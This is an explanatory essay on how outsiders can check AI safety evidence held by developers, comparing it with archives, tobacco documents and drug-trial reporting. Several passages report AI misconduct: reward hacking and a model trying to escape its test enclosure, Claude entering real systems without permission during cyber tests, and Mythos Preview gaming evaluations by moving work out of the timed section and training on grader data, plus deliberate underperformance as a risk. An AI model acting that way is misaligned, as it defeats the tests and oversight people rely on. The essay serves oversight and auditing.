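# How outsiders can verify AI safety and capability evidence that only the developer holds

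## The evidence developers hold and the part outsiders see

Developer-held evidence is the test results, logs, training records and other material about an AI model that only the company building the model can inspect or release. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rely on it when they tell the public how capable or safe a new model is. Most of it stays inside the company, so regulators, journalists, customers and academic researchers have to judge the claim from whatever the company chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or left out bad results.

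### What a developer holds

The most basic evidence a developer holds is the model itself. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A company may test one checkpoint in March and sell another in May, and the two can behave differently. Usually only the company can load the older checkpoint and examine it.

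Developers also hold the transcripts of their evaluations. An evaluation is a set of tasks or staged situations that testers give a model to see what it does, and a transcript is the full record of one attempt: the instructions, the model's output, any commands it ran and the results. Scores come from transcripts, so anyone who doubts a score needs to read them. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Outsiders can't repeat that search, and the count of four is only as reliable as the method used to produce it.

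Training records cover what the model learned from and what went wrong during training. Much recent training consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Sometimes the model finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic saw signs of this while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, a Japanese news report. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, reviewed them, and found loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with loopholes. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test enclosure and attack internal systems, which it had not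 done to a similar degree before the extra training. Faults in training tasks can therefore directly affect safety, and the public knows of these ones only because Anthropic wrote about them.

Monitoring logs record how people use a model from day to day and which exchanges an automatic filter flagged, but they can have gaps that the developer doesn't know about. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. From May 2025, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filter against help with biological weapons and the logging of its alerts on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges from some 50,000 contractors. Until Anthropic discovered it, the company did not know that a lack of alerts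 from these platforms was no evidence against misuse. Anthropic was still able to check the conversations afterwards with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 of them. Staff read the 62 that came neither from the company's own teams nor from deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly worrying misuse.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. A developer might ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI help, then cite the answers in an argument about risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used such a survey. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and judged that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions divided the possible answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated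 replies to surveys of this kind are hard to get. Giving outsiders access to the survey would not have fixed these problems, which weaken the evidence for the developer too.

Incident records are internal accounts of what went wrong with a model or safeguard, who noticed and how staff responded. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors see how a company divides its computing power, examine its governance records and interview its staff.

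### What it publishes

Most of what reaches the public comes from four kinds of document. One is the system card, which is released with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that system cards can give little detail about how the company got its results. They are also sometimes late or missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

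A risk report is a long argument about how much danger a company's models pose. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) into numbered claims, the first of which is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also covers a model the public could not use, known only as Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Such reports can exist in more than one version, and the general reader gets the public one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an early report. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

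Developers publish incident reports about particular failures. On 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude, during cybersecurity tests, reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered real computer systems without permission. Benchmark tables give the least detail of the four. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the table lists each model's scores on several benchmarks, usually as percentages. One score may summarize thousands of transcripts, and the score alone doesn't show which checkpoint the company tested, how many tries it allowed or which tools the model had.

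### Authentic, accurate, complete

A reader of one of these documents needs to find out whether the record is authentic, the result is accurate, and the released set is complete. An authentic record comes from the stated author and the stated date. A result is accurate if the test really gave that score and someone else marking it would agree. A complete set includes everything the company holds that bears on the claim, which is far less than everything it holds.

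A published record can be authentic and accurate but incomplete, and the claim it supports can be false. Suppose a company states that its new model cannot break into a corporate network without human help, and publishes a test log with fifty attempts and no successes. The log is the original file, and the testing team wrote it on the date it bears. A second marker reads all fifty transcripts and also counts no successes. But the team had run the same test in four other set-ups, with more time or better tools, and in two of them the model broke in. The company withheld those logs.

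The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had greatly increased the company's research speed but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that the internal version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. The public sentence may well be true, but a reader who took it to mean "comfortably below two" would have misunderstood the company's estimate.

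In another example, Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the misalignment section of the August report before publication, and printed the result. The model had access to many internal messages, confidential documents and the company's source code. The review took 24 minutes to generate, Clubic reported. It did not find that anyone had knowingly written something false, but it criticised one passage as more reassuring than the whole record supported, because a data-exclusion mechanism cited there had repeatedly failed. The absence of any finding of dishonesty deserves little weight, because a company's own product is a poor judge of the company. The criticism deserves more, since Anthropic could have left it out.

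Completeness is the hardest of the three to check because the evidence against it lies outside the document. Readers can see that something was redacted (removed before publication) if the publisher marks it, but they can't see whether other material was never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report in which Anthropic had made no specific redactions that it wanted METR to comment on. The report's argument still relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which readers saw only in summary. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

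The same caution applies to reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and cut nothing, which counts in the review's favor. But the three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they could assess Anthropic's argument without being able to say what the underlying transcripts and logs contained.

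### How far a result should move a reader

Few of these claims admit of proof, so the practical question is how much a given document should change a reader's confidence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined verifiable claims along these lines, as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

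**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's odds, even if it looks impressive.

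In the invented network test, a reader might start undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. A model that cannot break in might give a clean log in any one set-up 90 per cent of the time, with marking errors spoiling the rest. A model that can break in might give a clean log 30 per cent of the time, because the set-up hampers it. The likelihood ratio for a clean log is then 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so seeing one moves the reader's odds to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent probability that the model cannot break in.

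Now the reader learns that the company ran five set-ups and would have published any clean log. If the five results are independent, a model that can break in produces at least one clean log with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A model that cannot break in produces one almost every time. The ratio drops to about 1.2 and the reader's probability to about 55 per cent. The log is unchanged and still accurate, but it has lost most of its value as evidence.

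Outsiders won't have real figures this neat, but they can still ask how likely it is that the company would have had this same document to publish if the claim were false.

### Why developers withhold evidence, and why the reasons are hard to judge

Developers give several reasons for withholding evidence. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). For example, if a model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, the transcripts may contain that help. A full description of a filter would also show people how to get round it. Usage logs raise privacy concerns because they contain other people's conversations. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own staff, but customer data, legally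 privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this evidence confidential. Brundage and colleagues call for much deeper outside scrutiny in their 2026 paper, but they accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

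But outsiders usually can't check whether the reason given for a redaction fits the redacted passage, because they can't read it. The categories also overlap. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that they risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

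A company protecting a real secret would cite trade secrets or misuse to explain a redaction, but a company hiding an embarrassing result could just as easily cite the same thing. The stated reason is about as probable in either case, which means the likelihood ratio is close to one, so on its own it should hardly change a reader's view. It is therefore a mistake to treat every redaction as a sign of guilt or to take every explanation on trust.

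Outsiders occasionally learn something about what a developer has redacted. Anthropic cut one incident from the public version of its August risk report. Claude, which reviewed the full account, rated the incident as important and suggested that Anthropic could publish it in some form, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude may have misjudged the danger, and Anthropic may have had reasons that readers can't see. Still, a partial account seems to have been possible, and it is fair to ask Anthropic why it published none.

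## How archives, journals and developers differ in access and incentives

Historians and medical researchers have long had to judge evidence that somebody else holds. A historian of a government ministry depends on the papers the ministry kept, and a doctor choosing a drug depends on trials that the manufacturer usually paid for. Both fields have developed rules for handling such evidence, and both have well-documented cases in which the rules failed. The table compares the usual access and incentives at archives and scientific journals with those at AI developers.

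| | Archives | Journals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the record | Officials, firms and private people, in the course of their own business | Researchers, often with a sponsor's money | The developer's staff and software |
| Who keeps it | The maker at first, then the archive | Researchers or sponsors keep the data; the journal keeps the article | The developer |
| Who decides on release | The maker chooses what to hand over; the archive and the law set the terms of access | Authors and sponsors choose what to submit; editors choose what to print | The developer |
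| Who may inspect the originals | Any reader, once the archive opens the file | Regulators, for some drug trials; peer reviewers rarely | Staff, and any outsiders the developer admits |
| What a false record costs its maker | Trouble in the business at hand, because colleagues rely on it | Retraction, a damaged career, occasionally prosecution | Lost trust if someone finds out, and in some places a fine |
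| How it typically fails | Nobody wrote the thing down, or somebody destroyed the paper | Unwelcome results stay unpublished, and nobody checks the data | Outsiders see a favorable selection and can't tell what is missing |

The makers of archival and scientific records have more control over them than people tend to assume, but someone with different interests usually gets the record or a copy eventually. AI developers' records often never reach anyone with different interests.

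### Why archivists care who kept a record

Archivists judge a record partly by where it has been. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines provenance as the person, family or organization that created or received a set of records. Under the principle of provenance, archivists keep records from different sources apart, and they also try to preserve original order, the sequence in which the creator kept them. Where a letter warning of a cracked bridge was filed can show whether the chief engineer treated it as urgent or nobody opened it. An archivist who moved the letter to a new folder called "Bridges" would destroy that evidence.

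Hilary Jenkinson, who joined Britain's Public Record Office in 1906 and worked there for 48 years, developed a theory behind these habits. *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes* (Eastwood, 2004) describes how he insisted that staff preserve old labels, filing strings and sewing when rebinding a volume. *Stepping out from the Shadows* (Maher, 2010) quotes his view that the research value of archives depends on proving "an unblemished line of responsible custodians". During any gap in that line, someone could have added, removed or altered a page.

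Jenkinson's best-known argument is that, unlike memoir writers, people who keep records to do their jobs have no reason to slant them for historians. A clerk drawing up an army pay list, for example, needs it to be accurate enough for the soldiers to get their money, and he isn't thinking about historians. Jenkinson called this quality impartiality, but *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016) points out that the term does not mean that the records or their authors are trustworthy. The clerk may have added dead men to the list and pocketed their pay. But he was lying to the paymaster, and a historian who wants to know which regiment was in town that winter can still use the list.

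By the same reasoning, some developer-held evidence is more credible than the rest. An engineer who tells a colleague that a monitoring filter is broken wants the colleague to fix it, whereas a company writes a system card for customers, regulators and the press. If the engineer's message and the system card conflict, Jenkinson's argument is a reason to believe the engineer, though not a conclusive one. Internal reports have audiences too, and a team that wants approval for a launch may slant what it tells its managers.

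Jenkinson saw that selection undermines this advantage. Someone who picks out records for the future is thinking of posterity even if the clerk who wrote them was not, and taking papers away breaks their links to the ones that remain. He therefore wanted archivists to leave the choice to the offices that had created the records. He admitted that he had no suggestions for reconciling impartiality with selection. F. Gerald Ham, an American archivist, objected that letting creators designate the permanent record ignores the problem instead of solving it. His objection applies directly to a developer that publishes six transcripts out of thousands, because all six may be honest working records, but someone still chose them with an audience in mind.

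The Haitian anthropologist and historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) argues in *Silencing the Past* that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts for a narrative, and decide in retrospect what mattered. Power shapes the record from the beginning, because some events leave written traces and others leave none. His main subject is the Haitian Revolution, and he recovered the story of a forgotten colonel, a former slave, through a new reading of papers already in the collections he studied. There may be no papers to reread, however, if nobody who could write thought an event worth recording.

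Trouillot insists that different silences need different remedies, and the same applies to AI companies. Ordering a developer to publish a bad result it left out of its report would correct the omission, but it wouldn't help if the developer had deleted the logs or never run the test. In the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's monitoring of contractors, the record was never made, because the system didn't log the alerts. The company could reconstruct part of what it had missed only because the conversations survived.

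Jenkinson's and Trouillot's views on this are compatible. A record made for business is good evidence of the business it covers, but a poor guide to anything its maker did not need or want to write down.

### The tobacco industry's papers

The American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson kept papers of the sort Jenkinson valued. In a 1963 internal memo advising colleagues on strategy, its general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994 the company's chief executive testified under oath to a congressional committee that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

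*The move to open* recounts that in the same year, someone leaked confidential company documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who deposited them in the university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to make the library give them up. According to the UCSF Library, the court ruled in favor of the public's "right to know", and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. In 1998, Minnesota settled its lawsuit against the large cigarette companies. The UCSF Library notes that the settlement required the companies to put millions of documents into two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, and keep them open for ten years. UCSF Library's *Industry Documents Library* (2002) describes the online collection, which now holds 14 million documents.

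Researchers found evidence in the tobacco companies' internal files that the published literature did not contain. *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program* reports that the companies did much of their research with the explicit intention of never publishing it. Much of the evidence that second-hand smoke is toxic sits in these files. Internal papers can also complicate an outsider's account rather than confirm it. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris papers, found that the company's scientists consistently regarded addiction as having several causes, with factors other than the pharmacology of nicotine at least as important.

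The collection is incomplete even under court order, so finding no sign of lobbying in it is only weak evidence that none took place. The Philip Morris study observes that tobacco companies often label documents as privileged communications with lawyers to avoid releasing them. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* used about 1,000 documents to reconstruct the history of two international industry bodies, and warned that its account probably understated the bodies' activities because the companies had a history of destroying documents. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* acknowledges that the collection leaves out firms that nobody sued, such as Imperial Tobacco and Swedish Match.

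The penalty for misleading the public also came late. The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco industry under racketeering law in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies and ordered them to publish statements correcting their claims about smoking, nicotine and second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, and 54 years after Yeaman's memo, the statements first ran on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* records.

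AI companies have always known that a court may one day read their internal messages. Staff who expect this will write more carefully, copy in a lawyer, or phone instead of writing. The tobacco papers are so informative partly because many of their writers did not expect to be read this way, and an outsider who someday reads an AI developer's files should not assume they are as frank.

### What a journal's reviewers see

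Peer reviewers are specialists whom an editor asks to judge a manuscript before publication. They usually receive the text, tables and figures, but not the data behind them. They can object to a poor statistical method or an overstated conclusion, but they can't check that the patients in a trial existed. They also don't see studies that researchers never submitted. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, credits the psychologist Robert Rosenthal with naming this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In Rosenthal's worst case, the journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95 per cent stay in researchers' drawers.

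Drug regulation later made it possible to examine some unpublished studies. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, and state beforehand how it will collect and analyze the data. It must then report the results by those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. The same companies also publish trials in journals, which for a long time required much less. Turner, Matthews and colleagues, including Rosenthal, compared the two sets of records in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008).

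Researchers gathered the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, for 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. Colleagues had obtained the reviews of the eight older drugs through freedom-of-information requests, and the rest were on the FDA's website. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, as a last resort by certified letter with a deadline. For each article, they compared the result highlighted in the text with the FDA's verdict on the outcome the company had specified in advance.

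| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Companies or journals had left 23 of the 74 trials (31 per cent) unpublished. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 (51 per cent) positive. Of the 48 positive articles, 11 (23 per cent) described trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

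The journal articles also made the drugs look more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of the scores. The effect was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, which is 32 per cent higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. When the team used the FDA's numbers but counted only the published trials, the effect was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving out trials, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the published ones.

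In the 11 misleading articles, the outcome the company had specified in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine omitted that outcome, and two reported it after a more favorable one. A reviewer with the original protocol could have noticed the change in minutes. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had never submitted the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied only approved drugs, which beat placebo on average even in the FDA's figures, so the published literature had exaggerated a real effect.

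The comparison is useful for thinking about AI because the same companies supplied the evidence to both the FDA and the journals, and they had the same products to sell in each case. The FDA had a list of the trials, the methods fixed in advance, and the raw data, while journal reviewers had only a manuscript.

### The Surgisphere retractions and trial registration

Registration would not have prevented a different kind of failure in 2020. On 22 May that year, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug that many doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients. The study purportedly used the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and reported that those who received the drug died more often. The World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial within days.

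The records came from Surgisphere, a small company in Illinois. Its chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors, and the other three had not seen the raw data. Outside researchers soon noticed oddities. For example, the study counted more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded by the same date. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter of concern, and Desai's three co-authors commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. On 4 June the three co-authors retracted the article, saying they could no longer vouch for the data. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Covid-19 article based on Surgisphere's records.

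Two of the most prestigious medical journals had accepted these manuscripts. Surgisphere's stated reason for its refusal was plausible, since hospitals do protect patient records and an honest company might have said the same. The Australian death count was better evidence because it came from a source Surgisphere did not control. Three of the authors did not own the data and could withdraw their names, and an editor could mark the article as retracted. Readers of a system card have no such remedy, because it is normally up to the company that wrote it to acknowledge errors.

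Unpublished results have proved easier to deal with than unchecked datasets. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a clinical trial only if it had been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post their results. Readers could now see that a trial existed even if no article about it appeared, and could compare an article's outcome with the registered one.

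Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards, when registration had become normal for such trials. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary treatment had also improved and left new drugs less room to do better. But the drop is so large that the older literature was probably not a fair sample.

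Registration also depends on people complying with it. In 2008 Kay Dickersin, who directed the Center for Clinical Trials at Johns Hopkins, said that many studies still went unregistered or unreported and that the average person did not realize the US register was incomplete, in remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* that Paddock quoted. Nor does a register help with invented data. Still, it gives outsiders a count of what ought to exist. The reader of a system card has no such count. Nobody outside the company normally knows how many evaluations it started, so nobody can work out how many it left out. (A later section covers the formal models of such withholding.)

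### One company in every role

An AI developer typically designs or chooses the tests, runs them on its own model, marks the results and stores the transcripts. It also decides which results to publish on its own website, and it sells the model. A pharmaceutical company has just as strong an interest in its product, but it has to satisfy a regulator that has the raw data and a journal editor who has their own reputation to protect.

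Developers typically give outsiders access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Such an assessment is better than none, but the developer still influences which questions assessors answer.

Legal duties to disclose, which a later section describes, do not by themselves solve this problem. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined rules in California and the European Union that require developers to publish summaries of their training data. They describe an enforcement gap between what a company must disclose and any means of ensuring that the disclosure is accurate. Suppose a developer lists ten sources of data but omits an eleventh. An outsider with samples from the ten can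 test whether the model learned from them, for instance by measuring whether it assigns those texts a higher probability than comparable texts it never saw. To discover the eleventh, the outsider would first have to guess what it was. Shen and colleagues add that some false statements, such as those about how much data labelers were paid, leave no trace in the model and may come to light only if workers or suppliers complain.

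Private AI developers also have no deadline for handing over their evaluation logs. British government departments, by contrast, must generally transfer the records they select for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, so historians can plan around that date.

The underlying records may still be accurate. Jenkinson's argument applies to them too, because engineers need accurate test results to build a product that works, and a developer that falsified its own logs would mostly be deceiving itself. Problems are more likely to arise between the logs and the published report, because the person choosing what to include knows who will read it.

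### Does reputation keep developers honest?

One defense of this arrangement is that developers who expect to be in business for a long time have good commercial reasons to tell the truth, even when nobody is checking. They release several models a year to the same customers, regulators and researchers, who will doubt later reports if they lose trust in one. Employees can also resign and disclose what they know.

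Concern for its reputation can keep a company honest, but this depends on how likely outsiders are to find out if it misleads them. Suppose a misleading safety claim would bring a company an extra $50 million, and exposure would cost it $500 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $25 million, which is less than the company would gain from the claim. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to $100 million, twice the gain, even though the company has no more reputation to lose.

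The history of other industries is consistent with this calculation. Cigarette makers sold to the same public for generations and had valuable brands to protect, yet they misled people for decades because the contrary evidence was in their own files. Antidepressant manufacturers dealt repeatedly with doctors and journals, and the published record was still badly skewed. Surgisphere's data got much of its credibility from co-authors and journals with excellent reputations who had never examined it.

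Reputation should therefore work best for claims that users can test. If a company says that its new model writes good software, thousands of programmers will know within a week whether it does. Reputation should work much less well for a claim that a monitoring system functioned throughout the spring, or that an unreleased model showed no sign of deception, because outsiders may never find out if the claim is false. It also deters omission less than lying, because a company that left out an evaluation can say that it had doubts about the test, while a false number in a system card can cause a scandal.

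Working repeatedly with the same developer can also make outsiders less demanding. Even an honest assessor who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to phrase criticism of the current one gently. A long and friendly relationship between a developer and its reviewers is therefore not in itself a sign that the reviews are strict.

### Admissions that hurt, and admissions that sell

Historians, like courts, give extra weight to statements against interest, which are statements that damage the person making them. People seldom invent something to their own disadvantage, so they are much more likely to make such a statement if it is true than if it is false. Yeaman's memo is a good example. The three articles in Turner and colleagues' sample that correctly reported that an antidepressant trial had failed are lesser examples.

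Applying the rule to an AI company requires care, because an admission that seems damaging can also help the company. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable may alarm regulators and invite restrictions, but it also signals to customers and investors that the developer has built something powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, for fear that people would misuse it. The decision drew coverage far beyond the technical press, and some researchers accused the company of hype. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI may have been sincere in February, but its warning was also good publicity, so it did not deserve the extra credence that a damaging admission would.

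It helps to assess each claim in such an announcement separately. "Our model can find serious flaws in widely used software" makes the product look good. "Our filter failed to stop people using it for that" is more credible because it admits a failure. "We have since fixed the filter" serves the company again and needs its own evidence. A frank admission should not raise a reader's confidence in the reassuring claims around it, and a company may well include a small one in the hope that it will.

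A company's interests sometimes conflict, as with Anthropic's internal estimate that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. A higher figure would have impressed investors but worried people concerned about runaway AI development, while a lower one would have reassured those people but disappointed investors. The historian's rule about statements against interest doesn't help here, because neither a higher nor a lower figure would clearly be against the company's interest.

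A disclosure is also better evidence of candor when the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic could not count on keeping secret that Claude had entered other organizations' computers during the company's cybersecurity tests, because those organizations had their own logs and might have traced the intrusions. Its disclosure of the gap in its monitoring of contractors is better evidence of candor, because hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered that gap.

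## Stating a developer's claim so that it can be checked

A developer's claim usually reaches the public as a sentence or two in a system card or risk report. It often combines a test result with a conclusion about safety, and a reader may have good reason to accept the result but doubt the conclusion. In a guide for policymakers, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The second question needs the most detailed answer, because small changes in how a company runs a test can change the score a great deal.

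### The parts of a claim

The invented company in the first section claimed that its new model could not break into a corporate network without human help, and published a log of fifty failed attempts. To check a claim like this, an outsider can write down six things:

1. Which version of the model the company tested, and whether it is the version on sale. One product name can cover several checkpoints.
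2. Which property the claim is about. "Break into a network" could mean guessing one employee's password or taking control of every machine.
3. Which test the company used, including the tasks, the marking and what counted as a success.
4. Under what conditions it ran the test: the model's tools, its instructions (prompts), its budget of time and computing power, and the number of attempts.
5. What the result was, and how uncertain it is.
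6. What reasoning leads from the result to the conclusion about safety.

The outsider then marks each part as stated, missing or ambiguous. A part is ambiguous if two careful readers could interpret it differently and reach different conclusions. The outsider can use these marks to decide what to ask the company, but not to judge whether the claim is true.

Uncertainty is easy to overlook when the result is zero. A model with a true success rate of 6 per cent would fail fifty times in a row about one time in twenty. The fifty failures in the log therefore can't confidently rule out a 6 per cent success rate, and a model with that rate would almost certainly get into the network at least once in a hundred attempts.

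Companies often don't state the assumptions they rely on to get from a test result to a conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test. The first is that the testers thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm. The second is that a model that fails the test task is also unable to do the dangerous task. The third is that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. In the network example, the second assumption would be false if the test network had no staff who might click on a fraudulent link, because real companies have many such staff.

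Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own. Such a model might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of, or deliberately underperform on the test. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defense is inadequate. Outsiders can use the list of assumptions without accepting that policy.

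### How test conditions change a score

Suppose a company tests its new model twice on the same day, using a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The model scores 60 per cent in one set-up and 95 per cent in the other.

The set-ups differ only in the harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its moves and manages the information available to it. The lower score comes from a harness that the benchmark's organizers use for every company's models, and the higher one comes from the company's own harness, which keeps a better record of what the model has already tried.

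Both scores can be accurate. The 60 per cent score is the right one for comparing the model with a competitor's, because both models took the test in the same harness, while the 95 per cent score shows what the model can do with its maker's tools. If the company announces that its model has all but solved the benchmark, the announcement needs to state the test conditions, because the claim is true only in the company's own harness. If the benchmark measured a dangerous ability, the higher score would matter more, because people who want to misuse a model will also look for the set-up that works best.

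Developers can also get test conditions wrong by accident. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that during its tests of AI research ability, a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally take in at once. The company reran the tests for the older Claude Opus 4.6, updated the scores, and said this did not affect its earlier conclusions.

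Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task that measured how fast it could make some training code run, it moved the work outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the trials its checks flagged, and staff examined every run with a maximum score. A second tester who kept the runs with cheating could get quite different scores from the same model.

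Time limits affect which conclusions a test result supports. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. The model found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to devise, test and implement those four. But the model had very little time for experiments, and Anthropic described the results as a lower bound. They are good evidence that the model can do at least this much, but they do little to show that it could not have found the fifth insight with another day.

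### A sentence about staff productivity

Anthropic also surveyed technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with no AI help. It summarized their answers in one sentence: "The distribution is wide and the geometric mean is on the order of 4×." It cited this figure when arguing that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. A doubling would have mattered for a threshold in its safety policy. The table marks each part of the claim, using the card's discussion of AI research.

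| Part | What Anthropic published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, with no checkpoint or period of use | Ambiguous |
| Property | "Productivity uplift" compared with no AI help | Ambiguous |
| Test | A survey of technical staff | Stated, but the wording of the question is missing |
| Conditions | Nothing on how many people answered, how the company chose them or how long they had used the model | Missing |
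| Result | A geometric mean "on the order of 4×" | Stated roughly |
| Uncertainty | A "wide" distribution, with no range | Missing |
| Step to the conclusion | Research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less than a factor of two | Stated, but the estimates behind it are missing |

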